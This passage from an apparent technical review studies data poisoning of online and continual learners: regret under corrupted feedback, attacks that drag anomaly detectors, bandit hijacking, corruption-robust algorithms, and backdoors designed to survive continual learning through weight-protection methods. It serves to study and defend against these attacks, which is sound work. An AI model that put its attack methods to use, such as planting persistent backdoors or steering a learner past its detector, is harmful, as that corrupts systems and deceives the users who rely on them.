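Zhu and colleagues also found that clipping, a simple protection that caps the size of any single update, reduced the final one-step fall from 25.3 points to 4.6. Their own defence reduced it to 3.8 points. It compares the current model's output on each new image with that of an older saved copy, because poison fitted to the current weights tends to produce a larger difference than clean images do. When they made the attacker avoid such differences, the attack also weakened against an undefended model, where the fall shrank from 30 points to 5 under the strictest setting.

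In an interleaved test, the system makes its predictions on the trigger batch before it learns from that batch, so the batch's score would look normal. The damage appears in the next predictions, but a cumulative average would largely hide it, as one did with the abrupt changes in Gama and colleagues' streams.

### Regret on true and corrupted losses

A genuine score depends partly on how hard the examples were. Regret accounts for this by comparing the learner with the best fixed choice on the same examples. In the standard version of the problem, a learner has *N* experts, such as *N* fixed spam rules. In each round it divides weight among them, then sees each expert's loss. Its regret after *T* rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert.

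Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, add an attacker who changes the losses that the learner sees. The learner still suffers the true ones. Their example is a recommendation system in which malicious users distort the feedback, while the operator cares about how well it serves everyone else. They measure the total corruption, *C*, by taking the largest change to any expert's loss in each round and adding these up. There are now two regrets:

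true regret = learner's true loss − best expert's true loss

corrupted regret = learner's corrupted loss − best expert's corrupted loss

For any comparison expert, the two can differ by at most 2*C*, because the corruption can shift the learner's total and the expert's total by at most *C* each.

The invented example shows how much corrupted regret and true regret can differ. Suppose the two systems are fixed rules for a task with two possible labels, and the 100 false labels are attached to real items. On the labels that arrived, the absorbing rule makes 149 mistakes and the resisting rule makes 190. On the true labels, the absorbing rule makes 239, because its 95 "successes" on the false labels were errors, and the resisting rule makes 90. A learner that followed the absorbing rule throughout would have a corrupted regret of zero and a true regret of 149.

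Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, explains when each measure is appropriate. The corrupted losses matter when the attacker changes the experts' predictions themselves, because the learner then suffers those losses. If the attacker changes only what the learner observes, as with false spam reports, the true losses are the ones that matter. If the poisoned items are fabricated and no real user needed them classified, one can argue for leaving those rounds out. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) does this for a learner that infers an expert's aims from the expert's choices, counting only the loss on rounds with legitimate feedback. Counting this way in the example gives 54 extra mistakes instead of 149.

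Amir and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm keeps expected true regret to the order of

log *N* / Δ + *C*

however long the stream runs. Here Δ is the gap between the average losses of the best and second-best experts, and the uncorrupted losses are independent draws from an unchanging source. No algorithm can avoid the *C*. Suppose one of two experts is always right and the other always wrong, and the attacker reports zero loss for both during the first *C* rounds. The learner has nothing to go on, so on average it loses *C*/2. The result is reassuring about persistence, because in this setting corruption costs roughly its own amount and no more. It does depend on the algorithm. Another common form of the same method does nearly as well on clean data, but under corruption its regret can reach the order of *C*/Δ.

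For corrupted regret, Ito proves a smaller bound, of the order of log *N* / Δ + √(*C* log *N* / Δ). If log *N* / Δ is 10 and *C* is 1,000, the bound on corrupted regret is about 110 and the bound on true regret about 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Theorists can often move between the two measures. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) notes that two such definitions differ by about *C* and so have essentially the same bounds. That is reasonable in a proof whose bound already contains *C*, but for an operator who has only the corrupted feedback, *C* may be most of the damage.

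An attacker can exploit a learner's low regret. A bandit learner picks one action in each round and sees only that action's loss, just as a recommendation app learns only about the restaurant it recommended. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023), the attacker sees each choice and raises the reported loss whenever the learner doesn't pick the attacker's target, so that the target looks best by a margin of at least ρ. Every other choice then adds at least ρ to the corrupted regret, which is measured on the altered losses. If that regret is guaranteed to be at most √*T* over *T* rounds, the learner can make at most √*T*/ρ such choices. With ρ = 0.1 and a million rounds, that is 10,000, so the learner picks the target at least 99% of the time while still meeting its regret guarantee.

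The bandit attacker intervenes in only 1% of the rounds, yet the true regret can be enormous. This seems to contradict Amir and colleagues because the two papers count corruption differently. Amir and colleagues' attacker acts before the learner chooses, and their measure counts the largest change to any expert's loss in every round. The bandit attacker acts after the learner chooses, and only the change to the loss that the learner is about to see is counted. An operator therefore needs to know whether an attacker can see each decision before its feedback arrives.

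### When the opponent reacts

Both kinds of regret compare the learner with an alternative on a fixed record of losses. That works if the losses would have been the same whatever the learner did, but spammers change their messages in response to the filter.

Suppose a filter sends each blocked sender a notice explaining its decision, and spammers use the notices to write messages that no filter catches. On the recorded mail, a silent filter would have done just as badly, so the filter that sends notices has almost no regret. But if the operator had installed the silent filter from the start, the spammers would have had no notices to learn from.

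Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make this objection to the standard definition. Let *f*ₜ be the loss in round *t*, which may depend on all the learner's actions so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ. Then

ordinary regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *y* of Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*)

The second sum assumes that the learner plays *y* while the opponent reacts to the actions the learner really took, which is impossible. A learner can have low regret by this definition because it performs well, or because it has provoked the opponent into making every alternative equally bad. Arora and colleagues describe the second case as learning to make its competitors look bad.

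They propose policy regret instead, in which the opponent reacts to the alternative:

policy regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) − min over *y* of Σ *f*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*)

If the learner's choices are random, both definitions use expected losses. They agree if the opponent never reacts.

The prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, shows how far regret and earnings can diverge. In the version used in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), each player earns 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, but a player always earns more in any single round by defecting. Two players who follow tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, earn 0.6 every round. Their ordinary regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it is calculated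 as if the partner would have kept cooperating with a defector. If both players minimise ordinary regret, they end up defecting and earn 0.2 per round.

Policy regret is a stricter standard than ordinary regret, and no learner can keep it low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that any learner has some action *y* that it plays in the first round with probability *p* greater than zero. The opponent assigns zero loss in the first round. If the learner's first action was *y*, the opponent then assigns a loss of 1, the maximum, to every action in every later round. Otherwise the loss stays at zero. The learner's expected loss is about *pT*. Had it played any other action throughout, it would have lost nothing, so its policy regret grows in proportion to *T*. Its ordinary regret is zero, because in each round every action has the same loss. The learner cannot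 know in advance that *y* will trigger these losses, and it cannot stop them afterwards.

The situation improves if the opponent reacts only to the last *m* actions. Arora and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm by making it repeat each action for a block of τ rounds and then learn from the block's average loss. Only the first *m* rounds of a block still reflect the opponent's reaction to earlier behaviour. The rest show what happens when the learner sticks to one action. If the original algorithm's regret after *J* rounds is at most *R*(*J*), the policy regret of the new one is at most

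τ × *R*(*T*/τ) + *mT*/τ + τ

Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first by slowing the learning. If *R*(*J*) grows like √*J*, the best block length is about *T*^(1/3), and policy regret grows like *T*^(2/3). For a million rounds, the best block length is about 100 rounds.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) then showed that this rate is the best possible, under slightly looser assumptions about the range of the losses. The table gives the best achievable policy regret against several opponents, up to constant and logarithmic factors, with the value for a million rounds in brackets.

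| Opponent | Learner sees every action's loss | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Does not react | √*T* (1,000) | √*T* (1,000) |
| Does not react, but each change of action costs 1 | √*T* (1,000) | *T*^(2/3) (10,000) |
| Reacts to a fixed number of recent actions (two or more) | *T*^(2/3) (10,000) | *T*^(2/3) (10,000) |
| Reacts to the whole history | *T* (1,000,000) | *T* (1,000,000) |

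Limited memory is a strong assumption about an attacker, who can keep records indefinitely. Liu and colleagues add that the assumption can fail even when each player remembers only a few moves, since one early deviation can change the reply, which changes the next move, and so on. Recent work has looked for other limits. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but restricts the total size of the opponent's reactions. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, achieves a rate of √*T* against opponents whose memory is bounded or fades steadily, if small changes in the learner's behaviour cause only small changes in the opponent's. This is better than the *T*^(2/3) in the table because the opponent reacts according to one fixed rule, which the learner can gradually work out. An attacker who changes tactics does not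 meet that condition.

Nobody can calculate policy regret from a log alone, because it depends on reactions that never took place. Dawid's prequential approach deliberately excludes such hypothetical histories. The clean-run score has the same weakness if researchers obtain it by deleting the poison and replaying the rest of the stream, because this assumes that everyone else would have sent the same data to a system that behaved differently. That assumption is reasonable for photographs in a benchmark but doubtful for spammers, who may change what they send in response to the system.

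### What an attack report should state

A single figure for an attack's success can describe very different kinds of harm, so a report should give four.

The damage during the attack is the clean-run score minus the genuine score, averaged over that period. It measures what users lost, including losses the system later recovered from. For the accumulative attack on image streams, it would be only about two points until the trigger batch arrived.

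The final damage is the difference in held-out test scores between the models from the poisoned and clean runs, both saved at the point when the attacker stops. An attacker may target this final model or every model along the way, and *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) treats these as separate problems. The accumulative attack does most of its harm at the end.

Damage on trigger inputs needs a separate test, because a backdoor may not affect either of the first two figures. The tester adds the trigger to held-out inputs and counts how often the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. The tester should also run this test on the clean snapshot, since it will sometimes give that answer by mistake.

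Recovery time is the number of genuine examples the system needs after the attacker stops to return to within a stated distance of the clean run, such as one point. If the system has not recovered by the end of the experiment, researchers should report that and the experiment's length. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy straight after the trigger update, so their figures do not show whether the fall would last or whether ten clean batches would repair it.

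Some systems recover extremely slowly because the poison stops them from collecting the data that would correct it. Zeng and colleagues show this for UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that adds an uncertainty bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. Once fake bad reviews have pushed a restaurant's average far enough below the target's, the app stops recommending it, so no real customers visit and contradict the reviews. Only the bonus can bring the restaurant back, and while the app isn't recommending it, the bonus grows with the square root of the logarithm of time. With high probability, a restaurant with *n* reviews on record stays out until at least round exp(*n*δ²), where δ sets the size of the gap that the attacker created. If δ is 0.1, this is about round 22,000 for a restaurant with 1,000 reviews and about round 485 million for one with 2,000.

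## How an attacker's influence grows over time

Leverage is the change an attacker causes in a system's behaviour per unit of data controlled. The argument that interleaved learning increases leverage has four premises:

1. Outsiders can add data to the stream.
2. They can see the effect and adjust what they send next.
3. Updates take effect before anyone inspects them.
4. Later clean data does not undo them.

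If all four premises are true, each piece of poisoned data adds to the effect of the earlier ones. Whether anyone inspects the updates depends on the operator, and whether clean data undoes them depends on how the system forgets. The first two premises concern the attacker's abilities, and theorists have worked out how much those abilities help against several kinds of learner.

Outsiders can usually add data to a system that learns from its users, because the system has to accept what they send. *WAPP* (2026) describes a web firewall that learns from live traffic which requests to allow. The paper treats that traffic as part of what an attacker can target. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of click fraud. A bot repeatedly makes searches that bring up a company's advertisement and never clicks on it, until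 the platform's algorithm rates the advertisement as unpopular and shows a competitor's instead. How much influence an attacker gains this way depends on how the system combines new data with old.

### Dragging an average

One simple anomaly detector represents each example as a point, averages the points it has seen, and flags anything farther than a distance *r* from the average. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how far an attacker can move that average. The attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit, such as a malicious web request, that is currently farther than *r* from the average. He can't change stored data, but he can try to move the average close enough to the exploit by sending requests that the detector accepts as normal and learns from.

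The most effective point to send lies on the edge of the circle, in the direction of the exploit. It is one radius from the centre, so if it becomes one of *m* equally weighted points, the centre moves by 1/*m* of a radius. The attacker then sends another point from the new edge. If the detector started with *n* genuine points and keeps everything, the displacement *D* after *i* attack points, measured in radii, is

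*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

Each attack point moves the centre less than the one before, because the centre is an average over more points. But for the same reason, a detector that never discounts old data adapts more and more slowly to drift. The usual remedy is to give each new point a fixed weight of 1/*n*, as if the average covered only *n* points. Every attack point then moves the centre by the same amount, so *D* = *i*/*n*.

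Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Normally genuine data keeps arriving too. Suppose a share *v* of the new points comes from the attacker and the genuine points are still centred where they were at the start. On average, each new point changes the displacement by

(*v* − (1 − *v*) × *D*) / *n*

The attacker's push is constant, but the genuine points pull back more strongly as the displacement grows. The two balance at a displacement of *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*), which the expected displacement never exceeds.

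| New points come from | Weight of a new point | Displacement | Needed to move 2 radii if *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | Shrinks as data accumulates | At most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) | At least 6,389 attack points |
| Attacker only | Fixed at 1/*n* | *i*/*n* | 2,000 attack points |
| Attacker (share *v*) and genuine users | Fixed at 1/*n* | Levels off at *v*/(1 − *v*) in expectation | A share above two thirds |

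All three results assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state at every step, which fully satisfies the second premise. Even so, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the centre by no more than about 0.053 radii. With *n* = 1,000, he reaches 95% of this limit after about 3,150 messages, including about 160 of his own, and continuing for another year adds almost nothing. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) also distinguishes attackers by how often they can act, and calls an attack infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed however long learning continues.

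The *i*/*n* formula is exact for a detector that discounts its old average, and it holds on average for one that discards a stored point at random. A window that drops its oldest point is easier to attack under Kloft and Laskov's own update rule, although they treat it as essentially equivalent. For the first thousand steps, it discards genuine points that kept the average in place, so the attacker needs about 1,160 points instead of 2,000 to move the average two radii. Kloft and Laskov also simulated a detector that discards the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the stored data varied. The displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster when the data had more dimensions.

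The two-thirds figure assumes, unrealistically, that the detector learns from every genuine point, even those outside the circle. A real detector would reject such points as anomalies. The genuine points all lie within one radius of the original centre, so once the centre has moved two radii, practically none of them are inside the circle. Well before then, the detector would be rejecting the genuine points that pull the centre back hardest, so an attacker with much less than two thirds of the traffic might succeed.

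A further theorem drops this assumption and adds a safeguard. The detector learns only from points inside the circle, but if more than a share α of genuine points trigger false alarms, the operator restores a safe copy and stops the learning. If the genuine data are also spread symmetrically around their centre, the expected displacement is at most

(*v* + α(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α))

With 5% of the traffic and α = 0.5%, the limit is 0.058 radii, barely more than before. The halting rule works because it stops the attack while the detector is still learning from nearly all the genuine points. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, before learning from it, so that the false-alarm rate can be estimated reliably. A detector that does this no longer updates after every message. An attacker may also be able to use the halting rule to switch learning off by deliberately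 causing false alarms.

Real exploits require an attacker to move the circle much less than two radii. In tests on recorded web traffic, with 1,000 genuine requests for training, 20 kinds of exploit lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the circle. By the formula, an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. At such short distances, it hardly matters how much past data the detector keeps. An attacker who controlled all the new traffic could move the circle 0.179 radii with 179 points if the detector gave each new point a fixed weight, and with about 196 if it kept all past data. Genuine traffic provides nearly all the protection, so a busy site is much safer than one that a single script could flood.

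### Attacks on the final model and on every version

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, by Wang and Chaudhuri, compares attacks in two settings. In the semi-online setting, an operator trains a model on a stream and deploys only the last version, so the attacker tries to maximise that version's error. In the fully online setting, the operator relies on every version along the way, so the attacker tries to maximise the sum of their errors.

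The learner was a linear classifier that adjusted its weights after every example, by a step whose size is the learning rate. The rate was either constant, decayed slowly in proportion to 1/√*t*, or decayed quickly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the example's position in the sequence. By the 400th and last example, the slowly decaying rate was a twentieth of its initial value and the fast one was a four-hundredth. The attacker could alter a limited number of examples, within a fixed range of values that ruled out extreme outliers. The data were emails, images of handwritten digits and footwear, and artificial points. Without an attack, every learner was more than 90% accurate.

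Altering one example affects every later update, so its position in the stream matters. Trying every combination of positions would take far too long, so Wang and Chaudhuri used three shortcuts. One attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example would do the most harm. Another finds the best run of consecutive examples to alter. The third, Teach-and-Reinforce, alters a block at the start of the stream to teach the wrong model, then alters examples at regular intervals to maintain it. The first two worked best against the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce worked best against the whole sequence. The table shows where in the stream the first two mostly altered examples.

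| Learning rate | Attack on the final model | Attack on every version |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End of the stream | Start, or spread evenly |
| Slow decay | End of the stream | Start, or spread evenly |
| Fast decay | Start of the stream | Start of the stream |

An example can only affect versions of the model that come after it, so an attacker who wants to damage every version has to begin early. If he only wants to damage the final version, the best timing depends on the learning rate. If the rate stays high enough, recent examples overwrite older ones, and he does best to wait. If the rate decays fast, the first few examples largely determine the model and later updates are too small to correct it, so he does better to start early.

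Attacks on the final model were more effective than attacks on the whole sequence. This is evidence against the simple argument for greater leverage, since the continually evaluated system was harder to damage. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that a final model can depend heavily on a few examples, whereas a whole sequence of models depends on many. The same conjecture would explain why learners with a fast-decaying learning rate were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend averaging the most recent half of the model versions so that a few examples cannot dominate, but they did not test this. Averaging would make the system slower to follow drift.

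The experiment does not show that interleaved learning is safer than training on a whole data set at once, because the same online learner was the victim in both cases. One comparison suggests the opposite: attacks that exploited the order of the stream did more damage than an attack designed for batch training, which ignored the order, on all but the artificial data. The experiment used short streams and linear classifiers. The attacker also knew the entire stream in advance, so the experiment does not test an attacker's ability to watch the effects and adjust.

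### Planning without knowing the future

Real attackers do not know what everyone else will send tomorrow. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, remove that knowledge and treat the attack as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system at the lowest total cost. At each step the attacker sees the learner's current weights and the example that has just arrived. He may pass on an altered version of the example, and then pays

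λ × (distance between the model and his goal) + (size of the alteration)

where λ sets how much he cares about the goal. He tries to minimise the sum of these costs over time, with later costs counting slightly less.

The attacker's best alteration at each step depends on examples that have not yet arrived. He estimates what they will look like from those he has already seen, simulates a possible future, and plans a series of alterations. He carries out only the first one, looks at the new state of the model, and plans again. This method is called model predictive control, and engineers use it to run chemical plants and vehicles.

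In one experiment, the learner was tracking the centres of two clusters of numbers, whose true values were −1 and +1. The attacker wanted it to place them at −3 and +3. His total score over 500 steps, where lower is better, was 3,643 if he did nothing, 3,372 if he minimised only the immediate score at each step, and 1,265 if he planned ahead. An attacker who knew the whole future would have scored 1,256, which is less than 1% better. The planner made large alterations early, while the model was far from his goal, and then needed only small ones to keep it at the goal.

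Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ten streams drawn from real data sets. The planner matched the attacker who knew the future on the seven streams where it could plan 80 steps ahead. It did worse on the other three, where limited computing time restricted it to 20 steps. They also prove that the disadvantage of not knowing the source of the data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n* after *n* observations. This guarantee is too loose to explain the experiments, because with the experiments' discount factor and a data set of 200 distinct examples, it rules nothing out until the attacker has made nearly three million observations.

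These results support the second premise for a powerful attacker who can read the model's weights and alter every incoming example, neither of which a spammer can do. The other method, which uses reinforcement learning, needs somewhat less information because it works without a formula for the learner's updates. It learned an attack policy once, from 1,000 earlier examples, and achieved a cost of 1,267 in the cluster experiment. But it still had to observe the model's current state throughout the attack.

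### How far false labels can push a model

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study an attacker who changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. They use a standard theoretical model in which a "teacher" supplies the true labels and a "student" learns from them. The attacker mixes each true label with the label he would like the student to give:

altered label = (1 − *a*) × true label + *a* × target label

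Larger values of *a* cost him more, in proportion to *C* × *a*². For a linear student that learns from very large batches, the best attack eventually moves the student a fraction

*d* = 1 / (1 + *C*)

of the way from the truth to the target.

This fraction changes smoothly with *C*, but the student's accuracy changes abruptly. Suppose the labels are positive or negative numbers and the attacker wants to reverse all of them. The student's output is then (1 − 2*d*) times the correct output. If *C* is 1.1, *d* is about 0.48, and the outputs shrink to about 5% of their proper size but keep the right sign, so the student still classifies everything correctly. If *C* is 0.9, *d* is about 0.53 and every answer is wrong. An operator who monitored only accuracy would see no change until it collapsed, but one who monitored the size of the outputs would see them shrinking well before then.

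Learning from one example at a time helps this attacker. If he has to use the same *a* for a whole batch of *P* examples, the average student ends up at

*d* = 1 / (1 + *C* × *P*/(*P* + 2))

When *C* is 1, *d* is 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. It falls because the attacker can choose the best value of *a* for a single example but has to compromise on one value for a whole batch. If he can choose a separate value for every label, *d* is 0.75 whatever the batch size, so larger batches are little protection against someone who writes each false label individually. In the limit of very large batches with one common *a*, the best long-run attack uses the same value every time, so the attacker gains nothing by continuing to watch the student.

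The attacker in Margiotta and colleagues' paper looks only one update ahead but does almost as well as one who knows the future, whereas Zhang and colleagues' short-sighted attacker achieves very little. Both papers use the word "greedy", but the strategies differ because Margiotta and colleagues give the next state of the model a large extra weight, which they calibrate in advance to stand for its long-term value. An attacker may therefore not need elaborate planning if he has a good estimate of how long his changes will matter.

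The student also moves less if the attacker controls only part of each batch. With a share ρ of a large batch, *d* falls to 1/(1 + *C*/ρ), which is 0.09 when *C* is 1 and ρ is 10%. Unlike the anomaly detector, this learner has no limit set by the attacker's share alone. An attacker who can exaggerate labels without penalty can set *a* as high as 10, and could then bring the student all the way to the target with a tenth of the labels. If the system rejects labels more extreme than the target (*a* ≤ 1), the same attacker can move the large-batch student at most a tenth of the way. The anomaly detector has such a limit built in because it never learns from points outside the circle.

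In tests on images of digits, cats and dogs, four kinds of classifier lost their accuracy abruptly once the attack passed a critical strength. In the two larger networks, only the last layer was learning during the attack. None of the systems had defences, and the genuine images did not drift.

### Learners that choose their own data

In the settings discussed so far, the learner's predictions did not affect which data arrived. A bandit algorithm sees only the reward of the option it picks, so a false reward also changes which data it collects next. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attacker can exploit this with little total change to the rewards.

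As in the earlier attack on a learner with low regret, the attacker sees each choice and makes every option except his target look worse. Suppose he knows that a rival option is better than the target by 0.1 on average. Whenever the algorithm picks the rival, he lowers the reward by slightly more than 0.1, which makes the target look best. A good bandit algorithm tries options that look inferior only about log *T* times in *T* rounds, so he has to intervene only that often. In the remaining rounds the algorithm picks the target, and he does nothing. If he raised the target's rewards instead, he would have to intervene in nearly every round.

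A real attacker doesn't know the true averages, so Jun and colleagues have him keep running averages of the rewards he sees and lower each rival's average until it is safely below the target's. They prove that the total amount by which he changes the rewards still grows only with log *T*. This holds for UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, and for ε-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average and occasionally picks one at random. In a simulation, ε-greedy picked the inferior target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB picked it in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without it.

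The best evidence that an attacker's influence can grow over time is that the number of rounds he controls can grow much faster than the total change he must make to rewards. That total grows at most roughly in proportion to log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. Between ten thousand and ten million rounds, the number he controls grows a thousandfold, while log *T* rises only from about 9 to 16. In the UCB simulations, the attacker made most of the changes near the beginning, lowering the competing option's average reward so that the algorithm seldom tried it again. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives a lower bound on the total change needed to attack UCB, and an attack that comes within a factor of about log log *T* of that bound. It suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose partly at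 random.

The attacker in these proofs can change a reward by any amount, which is impossible if the reward is a click or a rating out of five. He must also be able to intervene in every round. Zeng and colleagues drop both assumptions in a theoretical model where the attacker can only add a limited number of fake results, each within the normal range. He still controls what standard algorithms choose in nearly all rounds, and the total amount of fake data he needs grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

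### What corruption-robust algorithms guarantee

Lykouris and colleagues start from a bandit algorithm that is not designed to withstand false rewards. It tries every option in turn and drops any that looks clearly worse than another. An attacker who corrupts roughly the first log *T* rounds can get the best option dropped, and the algorithm never tries it again.

Their solution runs several copies of the algorithm at once. A fast copy receives most of the data and reaches a conclusion early. Slower copies receive small random samples, and therefore only a small share of the corruption. A copy that gets one round in a hundred receives, on average, a hundredth of the false rewards. When a slower copy drops an option, the faster ones have to drop it too. The algorithm doesn't require an advance estimate of the amount of corruption.

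The guarantee depends on *C*, here the total corruption, measured as in Amir and colleagues' work on experts. With *K* options, the regret grows at most in proportion to

*K* × *C* × (sum of 1/Δ)

apart from logarithmic factors, where the sum runs over the inferior options and Δ is how much worse each one is than the best. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that regret has to grow linearly with *C* for any algorithm that keeps its regret logarithmic on clean data.

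Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replace the multiplication with an addition:

*K* × *C* + (sum of 1/Δ)

Suppose there are ten options, nine of which are each 0.1 worse than the best, and the total corruption is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound is 90,000 and the newer one is 1,090.

The algorithm never drops an option for good. It works in periods of increasing length and tries each option about 1/Δ² times per period, using only the previous period's estimate of Δ. A restaurant that looks bad because of fake reviews still gets a few customers in the next period, and their genuine reviews improve its estimate.

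An attack that controls almost every round while changing the rewards by a total of only log *T* is consistent with these guarantees, because the attackers differ in timing, just as Amir and colleagues' attacker differed from the earlier bandit attacker. The attacker in Lykouris and colleagues must set the rewards before the algorithm makes its random draw, whereas the one in Jun and colleagues sees the choice first and changes the reward only when the choice is a rival. If he couldn't see the choice, he would have to lower the rivals' rewards in every round, and the total change would grow in proportion to *T*. The second premise is therefore too vague. Seeing the effects of past data helps this attacker much less than seeing each decision before its feedback arrives.

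More recent work extends the guarantees to systems that use information about each user or option. When rewards depend linearly on *d* features, *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) gives the best possible regret as about *d*√*T* + *dC*. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) covers a much wider range of models, but its bound grows with √(*T* × *C*) for *C* corrupted rounds. If 1,000 of a million rounds are corrupted, that term is more than 30,000 before counting the complexity of the model. The paper also assumes that the attacker chooses in advance which rounds to corrupt.

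Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, let the attacker act after seeing the choice. Many bandit algorithms are especially vulnerable to this because they divide each reward by the probability of the choice, to make up for the rounds in which they did not pick that option. If an option has a 1% chance of selection, its reward counts a hundredfold, and so does any false change to it. An attacker who corrupts only the rare choices gets the most from each unit of corruption. Di and Gu nevertheless achieve a regret of about

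√(*dT* log *K*) + *dC*

which matches the best known rate without corruption, plus a term for the attack that no algorithm can avoid, up to logarithmic factors.

An attacker needs a much larger corruption budget to hijack such an algorithm. If the target is worse than the best option by 0.1, choosing it in almost all of a million rounds would mean a regret of about 100,000. With ten features, the formula gives a required corruption budget of roughly 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas log *T* is about 14. However, the operator has to specify the attacker's budget in advance. The guarantee no longer applies if this estimate is too low, and it allows a large regret even when nobody attacks if the estimate is too high.

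## How long poison lasts in a system that keeps learning

Later clean data does undo poison in some systems, contrary to the fourth premise of the argument for greater leverage. Once an attacker stops, genuine traffic steadily pulls a fixed-weight anomaly detector's average back into place. Neural networks are less predictable. Whether they recover depends on how they forget, and most continual learners include a mechanism designed to prevent forgetting.

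Poison can do lasting harm in two ways. It can teach the system something extra, such as a backdoor, which forgetting should erase. It can also make the system lose an old ability, and that harm lasts until the system relearns the ability.

### Ordinary backdoors fade

Learning a new task from clean data erases a backdoor as a side effect, because it changes the weights that store the backdoor. The clean data doesn't contradict the backdoor directly, since it doesn't contain the trigger. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes each and planted three well-known backdoors during the first task. At first, each trigger made the classifier label a picture of a dog as a cat, but within two or three clean tasks it was labeling the picture as a dog again.

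One picture is weak evidence, and the overall success rates are less reassuring. The three attacks still succeeded 73% to 75% of the time on average across the five tasks. That average includes the early tasks, when the backdoors were new, so the final rates were lower.

### Penalties on changing important weights

A penalty that holds weights near their old values also protects any backdoor an attacker can place in those weights. In Guo and colleagues' latent attack, the attacker controls the training of one task, and every later task is clean. The attacker finds the 2% of neurons on which that one task depends most and adds a small amount to the weights of most of them, while training on data in which 5% of the images carry a small patch and a false label.

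Guo and colleagues found that a backdoor lasted longer in important neurons, which changed less during later training, than in random ones. In one network, 200 important neurons changed by an average of 0.05 over four later tasks, while 200 random ones changed by 0.36. The backdoor in random neurons failed from the second task onward. With important neurons, the attack succeeded 82% to 95% of the time across six learning methods, two networks and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard penalty method, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on the larger network, whose clean accuracy was 82%, compared with 86% without the attack. Success fell by up to two points per task, a small loss over five tasks that could become large over a hundred.

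Guo and colleagues also describe a "blind" attack, which hides malicious code in the program that computes the training loss. The attack averaged 92%, but the code poisons every task, so the result shows little about what happens after the poisoning stops.

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows backdoors for much longer. Its systems classify the nodes of a graph, such as research papers linked by citations, and the trigger is a small cluster of extra nodes attached to the target node. The attacker controls training only on the first task, poisoning a small fraction of the examples, and 19 to 34 clean tasks follow. On the CoraFull dataset, with a penalty method called SSRM, the attack's success rate was 100% after the first task and 97.9% after 34 clean tasks. Accuracy on clean inputs was 86.6%, against 87.8% without the attack.

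The method designs the trigger so that learning the backdoor moves the weights in nearly the same direction as learning the genuine first task. The reasoning starts from an identity:

backdoor loss = clean loss on the first task + gap

Anti-forgetting methods keep the clean loss low. If the gap starts small and grows slowly, the backdoor loss stays low too. Each later update can widen the gap by at most

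(difference between the two gradients) × (distance the weights move) + *L* × (distance)²

where *L* limits how quickly the gradients can change. Similar gradients keep the first term small. But the bound adds up over every update, so it permits the backdoor to fade eventually if the weights keep moving. It explains how a backdoor can benefit from protection meant for clean knowledge, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is permanent.

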